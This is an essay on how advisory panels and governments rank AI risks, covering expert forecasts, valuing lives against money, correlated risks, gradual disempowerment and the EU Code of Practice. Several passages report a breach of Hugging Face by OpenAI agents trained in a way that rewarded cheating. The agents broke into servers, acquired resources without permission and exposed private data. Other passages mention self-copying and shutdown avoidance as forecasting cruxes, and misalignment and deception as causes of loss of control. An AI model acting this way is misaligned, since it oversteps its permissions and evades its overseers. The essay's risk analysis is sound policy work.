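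But faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger. A model that finds security flaws can help the engineers who repair them as well as the criminals who exploit them, and governments may respond more forcefully if they see capabilities jump. Someone who misjudged how well AI would do in a mathematics contest could still be right that society will prevent a catastrophe.

### When the two sides work together

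*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether superforecasters and specialists disagree because neither side has heard the other's best arguments. It brought together 22 participants in an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

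The participants read each other's arguments and discussed them at length, but hardly changed their views. Their remaining disagreement is hard to attribute to a lack of information.

They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

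An example with invented answers shows why even a good question narrows the disagreement so little. The concerned participant starts at 20% and would move to 27% if the testers found such a system, or to 17% if they did not. The sceptic starts at 0.12% and would move to 1% or 0.02%. If the testers find one, the gap grows from about 20 points to 26, because the concerned participant's estimate rises by more points. If they don't, it shrinks to 17. With a 20% chance of such a finding, the expected gap is 18.8 points, about one point less than at the start.

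The Hugging Face breach bears on this crux because OpenAI's agents acquired resources nobody had given them but did not avoid being shut down. Sceptics could take this as evidence that people will notice and intervene, while concerned participants could take it as evidence that people will notice late, so neither group would have to change its views much.

The groups were much closer when asked whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The sceptics generally expected dangerous systems to arrive later and societies to have more time to adapt. The closer long-term forecasts are of little help to an advisory council setting priorities for the next five years, because it needs to know when the risks will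 arrive.

Waiting until 2030 may not settle the matter either. Suppose a council trusts two advisers equally, and one puts the chance of a catastrophe by then at 20% while the other puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the council should raise its confidence in the second adviser only from 50% to about 55%, because the first also gave an 80% chance of no catastrophe. If one does happen, confidence in the first adviser should rise to about 95%, but that knowledge would come too late to be of much use.

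The lower levels of harm could provide a faster check. The 272 experts also estimated the chances of these, so by the end of 2030 somebody could compare the worst level each of the 24 risks had reached with the experts' probabilities for that risk. The comparison would be imperfect, because the risks overlap and people would disagree about which losses AI had caused. Still, if the experts had greatly overestimated the chances of the top two levels, 24 mostly minor outcomes would help show it.

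## Why is a technical failure hard to weigh against lost jobs or weaker democracy?

The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts puts an AI failure that kills 50 people at level 3, the same level as one that helps a government systematically suppress votes. Anyone who checks the experts' estimates in 2030 will have to decide whether two such failures were equally bad. Officials face similar comparisons whenever they choose between preventing a technical failure and protecting jobs or elections.

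### A million deaths or $100 billion

A risk reaches the top level of that scale if it kills more than 1 million people or causes at least $100 billion in losses. To compare deaths with financial losses, economists use the value of a statistical life, which EPA staff explain with a survey. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

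At $10 million per life, 1 million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the $100 billion on the same row of the scale. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026, sets a higher value of $14.2 million per life for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised this value from $9.1 million for 2012 to keep up with prices and real incomes.

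The table compares the lowest death toll and the smallest financial loss at each of the top three levels.

| Level | Fewest deaths | Value at $14.2 million each | Smallest financial loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Substantial | 1 | $14.2 million | $1 million | 14 |
| 4. Severe | 100 | $1.42 billion | $100 million | 14 |
| 5. Catastrophic | 1 million | $14.2 trillion | $100 billion | 142 |

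A risk that causes financial losses therefore reaches each severity level more easily than one that kills people, and the difference is ten times larger at the top level. One of the experts calculated that if 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, this would rate as a catastrophe on the scale, even if society were flourishing. A technical failure that killed 100,000 people would rate only as "severe" by its death toll, although those deaths would be equivalent to $1.42 trillion.

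This probably raised the scores of economic risks, but the scale may also have lowered them. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security failures than for gradual economic and social change. They also concede that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares the top level with 1 million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. Organisers could also ask about each kind of harm separately and publish the chance of a million deaths beside the chance of a $100 billion loss. But with eight fields, two scenarios and ten areas of harm, an average participant would have to fill in 160 sets of probabilities instead of 16, so the organisers would probably have to limit the questions to two or three areas.

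### When the value of a life decides the order

Converting deaths into money gives every risk the same unit, but the order can then depend on the conversion rate. Take a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack kills 1 million people, and an 80% chance that AI disrupts an industry at a cost of $200 billion. The expected toll of the attack is 10,000 deaths, and the expected cost of the disruption is $160 billion. The two are equal when

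$160 billion ÷ 10,000 deaths = $16 million per death

The economic risk is larger than the attack if a life is valued at less than $16 million, and smaller if it is valued at more. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives analysts a low, a central and a high value for a life. An earlier edition of HHS's *Standard RIA Values*, its figures for regulatory impact analysis, includes a row for 2030.

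| Value per life | Origin | Expected loss from the attack | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.5 million | HHS, low value for 2030 | $65 billion | Economic disruption |
| $13.9 million | HHS, central value for 2030 | $139 billion | Economic disruption |
| $14.2 million | Department of Transportation, 2025 | $142 billion | Economic disruption |
| $21.2 million | HHS, high value for 2030 | $212 billion | Attack |

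Two officials could both follow the government's guidance and put different risks first, because the guidance allows a wide range of values. According to HHS's *Standard RIA Values 2026* (2026), the range comes from a literature review with estimates from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars.

The order is just as sensitive to the probability of the attack. At $14.2 million per life, it reverses if the probability is 1.13% instead of 1%, and no expert can distinguish those probabilities for an event that has never happened. The method also goes beyond its evidence, because economists derive these values from small risks to individuals. An attack that killed a million people would harm hospitals, families and governments much more than a million unconnected fatal accidents spread over many years, so multiplying deaths by $14.2 million may understate the loss.

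A panel can avoid putting a dollar value on a life by publishing the break-even figure, such as "The attack ranks first if a life is worth more than $16 million." A minister can then see exactly which judgement she has to make. If the panel published only a ranking, it would be making that judgement for her without saying so.

### Can democracy have a price?

Many people who accept a value of $14.2 million for road safety would refuse to put a price on rights or democratic norms. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit can measure both. One argument that such values exist starts with an official who cannot say whether a rigged regional election is worse than a loss of $50 billion. If the two were equally bad, adding $1 billion to the loss would make it worse than the election. But the official still cannot say which is worse, so the two were not equally bad to begin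 with, and neither was worse than the other.

A sceptic would reply that the official is only unsure which harm is worse. Someone who cannot tell which of two distant hills is higher would still be unable to tell if one were a metre higher, even though both hills have a definite height. The argument therefore shows that people cannot always say how much of one harm would be as bad as a given amount of another, but it doesn't prove that no such amount exists.

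A better objection is that economists find prices by studying what people would pay, and rich people can pay more. If a government valued a fair election by adding up what each citizen would pay for it, a billionaire's wishes could outweigh those of thousands of cleaners. But an election is fair only if each citizen has one vote, so the method violates the norm of equality it is supposed to measure.

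The usual reply is that governments put a price on such things anyway when they set priorities. Suppose a government has $100 million left in its budget and can either protect an election from forged videos or pay for checks on medical AI that would prevent 20 deaths. If it protects the election, it treats that protection as worth at least 20 lives, or $284 million at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life. The next year it faces the same choice, except that the checks would prevent only five deaths, and it pays for the checks. If it had written down a price for protecting an election, it would have seen that making the two choices the other way round would still protect one election but prevent 20 deaths instead of five.

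This reply is convincing about consistency, but it proves less than its supporters often claim. The first choice shows that the officials valued the election at 20 lives or more, but that valuation could be wrong. A government can also forbid some trades outright, such as taking away someone's vote to save money, however large the saving. Such a ban works well for deliberate acts but less well for risks, because no government can reduce the chance of election fraud to zero, and somebody still has to decide when further protection costs too much.

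A recent American dispute shows what can happen when an agency stops using prices. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of limits on air pollution. Lubin reports in *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life* that for about 30 years the agency had valued a statistical life at around $11.7 million, adjusted for inflation. Critics complained that the new value was effectively zero, since the agency would still count what the limits cost companies. A spokesperson answered that "dollars and cents don't define" the worth of clean air and safe water.

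The EPA's official reason was uncertainty in the estimates, not a principle about the worth of life. In Resources for the Future's point-by-point rebuttal, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists object that regulators have always had to work with uncertainty. Mondaq's legal commentary *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) considers the outrage exaggerated, because the agency will still estimate how far its rules reduce emissions and the Clean Air Act requires it to set limits without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health.

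So a legislature can require protection for something without putting a price on it. But a panel that ranks AI risks has no such law to follow. If it reports the cost of lost jobs in dollars and the damage to elections in words, a finance ministry will probably find the dollar figure easier to use.

A panel can compare the two without naming a price for democracy. If a $2 billion programme would lower the chance of an authoritarian takeover by one percentage point, it is worthwhile as long as avoiding the takeover is worth more than $200 billion. Many people who couldn't name a price would agree that avoiding it is worth more than that. If the programme lowered the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the threshold would be $200 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year, and far fewer people would agree. If even this comparison seems inappropriate, a panel can keep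 separate lists for different kinds of harm, as EPA staff did in 1987.

### Causes on the same list as their effects

Several risks in the 272-expert study, such as the race between developers and the opacity of models, cause most of their harm by contributing to other risks in the study.

The experts differed on whether a risk's score should include harm it causes through other risks. One mostly excluded such harm, writing that a lack of transparency has no meaningful effect on society in itself because other entries describe its consequences better. That expert gave it a low but nonzero chance of harm. Two others included such harm. One raised the scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that companies in a race might cut corners on safety and cause severe disasters. The other gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, arguing that it leads directly to racing and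 unsafe deployment. Saeri and colleagues averaged estimates made by both methods.

Some invented probabilities show the double counting. The chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 20% if the race between developers continues and 10% if it stops, and there is an 80% chance that it continues. The overall chance of an attack is then

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

Stopping the race would reduce the risk from cyberattacks from 18% to 10%, so the race accounts for 8 of the 18 percentage points. Listing cyberattacks at 18% and the race at 8% would count those 8 points twice, making the total risk look like 26% instead of 18%.

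The double counting can also change the ranking. If the race adds another 6 points to the chance of a disaster from misalignment and 5 points to the chance of a major industrial accident, the race's score rises to 19 and it outranks cyberattacks. That ranking is useful to a legislator, who could reduce three dangers with one law, but it would mislead the head of an emergency service, who has to prepare for attacks and accidents and can do nothing about the race.

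A panel could serve both by tracing how each harm comes about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does this with flowcharts that lead from a hazard through one or more events to the harm. A simple flowchart for the breach of Hugging Face would start with training that rewarded cheating, continue with agents breaking into another company's servers, and end with the loss of private data. The panel could then rank the harms on one list and the causes on another, ordering the causes by how much harm would disappear without them. Ranking the causes would require pairs of estimates like the 20% and 10% above, but the Delphi study collected only one overall estimate for each risk in each scenario.

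### Eighteen risks at 10% each

The study's headline finding, that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, does not reveal how likely a catastrophe is. Taking exactly 10% for each, the chance of at least one catastrophe if the risks are independent is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

If the 18 catastrophes always happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one is only 10%. Saeri and colleagues estimated neither figure. They note that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

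A shared cause would put the answer in between. For example, there might be a 20% chance that companies race and governments fail to regulate them. Each risk would then have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 2.5% chance otherwise, which still averages to 10% for each risk.

| Relation between the 18 risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 0.6% |
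| Shared cause | 49% | 16% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in every row. The shared cause makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens, but makes six or more about 25 times as likely as if the risks were independent. These cases call for different preparations because a government can send its engineers, doctors and money wherever they are needed if disasters come one at a time, but not if a cyberattack, a financial crash and a collapse of public trust arrive in the same month. A shared cause also makes prevention more efficient, because removing it lowers all 18 risks.

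The categories also overlap, which makes their entries more dependent on one another. If a misaligned agent shut down several countries' power grids, that single disaster could count as a catastrophe under three entries.

It would have helped a lot if the organisers had also asked each expert for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe of any kind by 2030. They could have checked the answers, since each expert's overall figure should be at least as high as their highest figure for a single risk. Asking which risks would occur together is harder because 24 risks form 276 pairs, but the five leading risks form only ten, which might be manageable.

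### Sudden disasters and slow decline

Most people picture an AI catastrophe as an event that happens at a particular time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view. It is common in discussions of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The paper quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that such a catastrophe must be a single decisive event rather than several events that are bad in combination.

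Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms, which most people would classify as ethical or social risks, can accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. If so, lost jobs and misinformation are not necessarily milder problems than loss of control, because they could lead to an equally bad outcome more slowly.

A panel could underestimate a threat to democracy if each expert rates only one part of it. For example, suppose a democracy has five checks on its government, such as courts and a free press. It can survive the failure of any two, but if three fail, the government can stay in power permanently. Without AI, each check has a 20% chance of failing over some period, and the chance that at least three fail is about 6%. If AI raises each check's chance of failure to 30%, the chance that at least three fail rises to about 16%. An expert who rated only the damage to the press or the courts would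 see that risk grow by half and report a moderate problem, even though the chance of permanent rule had nearly tripled.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for such a decline. Economies, states and cultures have always needed people's work, thought and consent. This gives ordinary people some power, since workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote a government out. As AI replaces people, that power weakens. For instance, a government funded by taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from a few companies that ran on AI, it would have less reason to do so, and a general strike would hardly affect it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an AI system hostile to people.

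*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* presents a similar scenario as a flowchart. AI systems become capable, companies adopt them widely, and people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford basic necessities. The paper calls this gradual loss of control. Panels usually class loss of control as technical and job loss as economic, but here job loss is a step towards loss of control. Better alignment may not prevent it, since it could happen even if every system does what its owner wants. The paper concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

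*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption could fail. People without wages buy less, which might reduce the revenue that pays for new AI systems, and voters who are losing their jobs might demand limits while their votes still count. But companies could sell to each other and to the owners of capital, and a government that feared falling behind its rivals might resist the voters. Nobody has evidence that settles which of these effects is stronger.

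A slow risk is also hard to place in a ranking that stops in 2030, because most of its damage may come later even if the best time to prevent it is now. One of the 272 experts chose loss of human agency as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years, which might be the only period when the worst outcomes can still be prevented. A severity score for 2030 does not reflect this urgency. A panel could instead ask when the harm would arrive and when prevention would become much harder. It could also follow statistics that would show a decline early, such as workers' share of national income or the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

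### Who bears the loss

A total doesn't show how a loss is distributed. A loss of $100 billion could mean that 1 million engineers lose $100,000 each or that all 8 billion people lose $12.50 each. In the first case, many families could lose their homes, while in the second, hardly anyone would notice.

The method determines whether the engineers' lost wages count as a loss. If AI does their work equally well and at little cost, their employers save about $100 billion. An economist who adds up gains and losses across society would record a transfer from workers to shareholders and a net loss close to zero. A panel concerned with inequality would record the full $100 billion. The same event could therefore rank near the top of the panel's list and near the bottom of the economist's.

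The value of a life raises the same problem. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at double the adult rate. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026), a summary of the commission's latest notice, reports that the commission returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026. The notice, in the Federal Register (2026), cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who had told the commission that its approach had no sound rationale. In the earlier example, if half of the million victims were children, doubling the value of their lives would raise the average from $14.2 million to $21.3 million, and the attack would then outrank the economic disruption.

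International panels have a harder problem because the value placed on preventing a death can depend on income. The US Department of Transportation raises its value as Americans' real incomes rise, so the same method would give a lower value in a poorer country. If that value were a tenth of the American one, an AI failure would have to kill ten people there to rank equally with a failure that killed one person in the United States. A UN body could hardly defend that ranking. It could avoid the problem by using one value everywhere, but that value may be far above what people in poor countries can afford to pay for safety.

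Technical failures also affect some people more than others. One of the 272 experts gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. The formula may still be accurate on average, and a general rating of "robustness" would reflect that average. Another expert pointed out that someone refused a loan by a bank's AI isn't a user of the system, so a survey of users would miss that harm.

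Some economists give more weight to poor people's losses. Under one common rule, the weight is inversely proportional to income, so $1,000 lost by someone who earns $20,000 counts as much as $10,000 lost by someone who earns $200,000. People disagree about the right weights, just as they disagree about the value of a life. A panel can at least publish the unweighted losses for each group so that readers can apply their own weights.

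### Risks with and without a record

Experts can base estimates for cybercrime on years of recorded losses. They have no comparable data for misalignment, dangerous capabilities or the concentration of power. Gaps in the evidence affect both technical and economic risks. There is some record of unreliable medical software, but none of a misaligned system killing thousands of people. Employment statistics are excellent, yet studies still conflict over how much of the change in employment is due to AI.

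A record may also measure something slightly different from the risk. One expert supported a high score for power centralization by noting that the ten largest companies now make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That figure depends on share prices, so a crash could reverse it. It is weaker evidence about whether those companies can dictate terms to a government, which is closer to what people fear.

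A few years without a catastrophe provide little reassurance. Five such years are statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual chance of catastrophe anywhere from zero to 45%. Officials who rank only the harms they can count will almost automatically put fraud above misalignment, while those who rely on imagination may do the reverse, because a story about a rogue AI is easier to remember than one about a stolen password.

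Near misses such as the breach of Hugging Face can provide some of the missing evidence. If companies reported them consistently, a panel could estimate how often the early steps toward a catastrophe occur, even if no catastrophe has ever happened. The panel would still have to guess how often those steps would lead to one.

Saeri and colleagues also suggest repeating the survey as AI develops and bringing opposing experts together in adversarial collaborations. Repeated surveys would show whether opinions change with the evidence. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk published in 2024 hardly changed anyone's mind, so there is less reason to expect much from another.

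Further research is more useful for some risks than for others. Two risks may both be estimated at 10%, one because decades of data put it between 9% and 11%, the other because half the experts say 1% and half say 19%. More research on the first would barely change a government's budget. If research showed that the second was really 19%, the government would have good reason to spend more on it than on the first, and if it was really 1%, the government could move most of that risk's funding elsewhere.

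## How do rankings affect what governments do?

An advisory council's priorities take effect only when somebody with authority turns them into a law, a budget or an agency's instructions, and that person may keep some priorities and drop others. For example, the European Union published several drafts of a code that tells AI companies which risks they must always assess, and the list of risks changed across drafts.

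### How the EU arrived at four risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Its preamble gives examples of such risks, but its articles do not list which ones a company must check.

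*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code that fills this gap as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the think tank CSIS, dates the code's first draft to 14 November 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper, that draft listed six types of risk, but the list later got shorter.

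| Version | Risks on the main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the main list, if illegal and large-scale |
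| Third draft, March 2025 | The second draft's list without discrimination | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains how its drafters chose which risks to list. Some of their criteria came from the AI Act's definition. Others were whether the harm could spread quickly, set off further harm, be irreversible, or result from the actions of a few people. Readers are meant to interpret the list in light of each risk's severity and probability, but the draft estimates neither.

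Under the draft's third set of criteria, which it calls practice-oriented, a risk had to be sufficiently recognised in major international documents. The draft lists four: the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body, and the OECD's report on future AI risks, which was only a month old. Advisory councils therefore helped decide, through their reports, which risks companies would have to assess.

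But the drafters chose risks for being recognized rather than for ranking high. They left race dynamics, concentrated power and inequality off the main list, although all three were among the OECD's ten priorities. They included loss of human oversight, even though respondents to the UN's 2024 survey had ranked unintended autonomous actions 13th out of 14.

The remaining practical criteria probably explain much of this. Companies had to be able to assess the risk meaningfully, and someone had to have shown that at least parts of it could be assessed. A developer can test whether its model finds software flaws, but it cannot test in a laboratory whether the model will widen inequality in a country or whether racing a competitor will make both companies careless.

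The agreement between the panels and the code is less impressive given that Bengio, who led the interim scientific report, also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the code.

### Why discrimination became optional

Meyer (2025) points out in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that the first two drafts clearly instructed companies to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The second draft described how discrimination could spread from one model to many people if employers or banks used it for important automated decisions, or if developers built other products on it and passed on its bias. The third draft listed this risk, along with risks to democratic processes, only "for potential consideration".

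The change affected what companies and assessors had to do. For each risk on the main list, a company had to define levels of danger, including one it would consider unacceptable. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified. A company that left discrimination off its list would therefore not have to define an unacceptable level of it, and the assessor would not have to ask why it was missing. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the European branch of a digital rights group, makes both points. It adds that the draft discouraged companies from looking for optional risks, because they were to select one only if it was specific to the most advanced capabilities.

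That condition was the drafters' main legal argument. They read the Act as covering only risks that result from what the most advanced models can do and older ones cannot. Suppose two models screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 12% of qualified candidates from a minority, compared with 8% of other qualified candidates. The older model screens 1 million qualified minority candidates a year, so the higher rate leads to 40,000 extra wrongful rejections. Many more employers use the newer model, which screens 50 million, so its extra rejections come to 2 million. The newer model's capabilities did not cause the bias, so the drafters would not consider the risk systemic. CDT would, because the Act also mentions reach, and the newer model's wider use makes the harm 50 times larger.

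CDT also argues that bias can be related to capability. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for the newest models, at least one form of discrimination might meet even the strict test.

The drafters also argued that other laws were better suited to these risks, including the EU's data protection regulation, its two laws on online platforms and markets, and the AI Act's own rules for finished AI systems. CDT replies that each leaves a gap. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover a developer that only sells access to its model. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage risks to rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce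 through the system's design or by providing technical information. A bank that builds a lending tool on someone else's model can change the tool but can do little about bias in the model.

An open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), addresses another defence of the draft, that discrimination arises more clearly in finished products than in models. This is partly true, since a model may treat people unfairly when it ranks job applicants but not when it translates a recipe. The signatories, who include the children's rights group 5Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, answer that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks even where others have duties too. In a separate response, the Ada Lovelace Institute compares models to car engines, because regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle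 that uses it. The comparison supports testing models for bias, but a car with a good engine can still be unsafe, so finished products would need testing too.

The other defence was that companies would find a code easier to follow if it resembled the safety frameworks they already used. The signatories objected that nearly all of those frameworks omit human rights, so a code modelled on them would too. They also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" to win signatures.

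Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to the Commission. In their letter, which Meyer quotes, they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, suspected pressure from the United States. Marietje Schaake, one of the code's drafters, responded that the letter was strongly worded on the law's scope and that the drafters looked forward to discussing it.

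Companies were not satisfied either, Kroet (2025) reports in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. Hugging Face, which the OpenAI agents broke into the following year, had objected to the selected risks since the first draft. Its *EU AI Act* comments support regular updates to the code so that companies can concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead. The dispute was therefore not simply between companies and campaigners. Pressure and a sincere reading of the law would both have led to the same shorter list, so the list alone cannot show which mattered more.

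### What the final code requires

The final code left the main list at four risks that companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also gave fundamental rights more prominence than the third draft had. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names five types of risk that companies must consider when they look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Its examples include non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power, but not job losses.

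A company must therefore consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that the risk is not systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Reach is only a contributing characteristic. The 2 million rejections in the hiring example could still fail the first condition, so the drafters moved discrimination closer to the main list but kept the interpretation that had removed it. European Parliament members Benifei and Michael McNamara welcomed the result as a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

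Technical risks feature prominently in the code. Loss of control is on the main list, with misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals named as possible causes. Discriminatory bias, hallucination, unreliability and collusion between models appear in a separate list of possible sources of systemic risk. This avoids some of the double counting seen in expert surveys, because a company examines unreliability as a cause of harm without having to score it as a separate harm.

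The 272-expert study could not have influenced any of this because its first round took place two months after the code appeared, but the two can still be compared.

| Leading risks by severity (Saeri and colleagues) | Treatment in the final EU code |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Divided among the four main risks; capabilities also listed as sources |
| Competitive dynamics | Absent from the lists of risks and sources |
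| Weapons and cyberattacks | Two of the four main risks |
| Concentration of power | An example to consider |
| False information | An example to consider; hallucination listed as a source |

The risks at the top of the code are those a developer can look for in its own model. The experts also considered developers highly responsible for addressing AI risks, but a single developer could not easily stop a race between developers. If a legislature relied on the code alone, nobody would be responsible for addressing that risk.

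The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also ranks serious incidents by how soon a company must report them. Once a company knows that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. An official could not derive this order from a list of risks ranked by severity, since few people would consider a stolen file worse than a death. The deadlines presumably reflect how much a quick warning can achieve, because a breach may still be spreading when the report arrives.

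### What the EU's scientific panel can do

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the group that wrote the code. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places with renewable two-year terms. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, on matters such as how to evaluate models and which ones to classify as carrying systemic risk.

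The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, which it can issue if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the amount at which the Act presumes high capabilities. If the panel finds that the model still matches the best ones at breaking into networks, it can alert the Commission, which may then place the model under the stricter rules. The Commission may also do this on its own initiative, or decline to act on the alert.

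This gives the experts more influence over a decision than the UN panel has, but only over individual models. An alert does not add a fifth risk to the code or require the Commission to put cyberattacks ahead of discrimination. The experts can make officials look at a danger they had missed if it comes from an identifiable model. A slow decline in employment caused by hundreds of products would be much harder to put in an alert.

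Staff numbers also limit what officials can do with advice. In a statement accompanying the final code, its chairs and vice-chairs recommended enlarging the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They worried that it was nobody's job in the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier, because staff were always working to urgent deadlines. They wanted a foresight unit and a review of the code about every two years. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold. If the same staff had to supervise all of them, each model would get much less attention, however the risks were ranked.

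### Narrower remits in Britain and the United States

Governments can also change priorities by changing an agency's purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government said this would protect citizens and national security, and build the confidence that would let AI contribute to economic growth. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change.

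The Ada Lovelace Institute was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. Its objection has some force, because about two weeks earlier the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government had commissioned and supported, had covered bias. No new finding had shown that the problem was smaller. The government could reasonably reply that equality law and other regulators deal with discrimination, while few public bodies can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. That argument is about who should deal with bias, and it holds only if the other regulators have the staff and access to do so.

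The US government followed in June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that censorship and regulation had too often been justified in the name of national security, and that the new centre's standards would not hold innovators back. The centre would evaluate "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems.

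Critics objected to the American institute's change of direction before it was renamed. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". A researcher at one partner organisation told the magazine that algorithms which discriminate by income or other characteristics might now go unchecked.

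Neither government based its decision on a published ranking of risks. Both kept the dangers closest to national security, which also score highly in the 272-expert study, so a minister could cite that study in support today. But the same experts put concentration of power almost level with weapons and cyberattacks, and neither institute took it on. Researchers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, but the worst forms of misalignment have not been observed, so a strict reading of the American word "demonstrable" would exclude them until they had caused harm.

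### How a breach changed the UN panel's agenda

The UN panel's July report covered seven fields without prioritizing any of them. The concerns it raised ranged from sycophantic chatbots and AI agents that disobey instructions to the unequal spread of AI. According to UN News, the report cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

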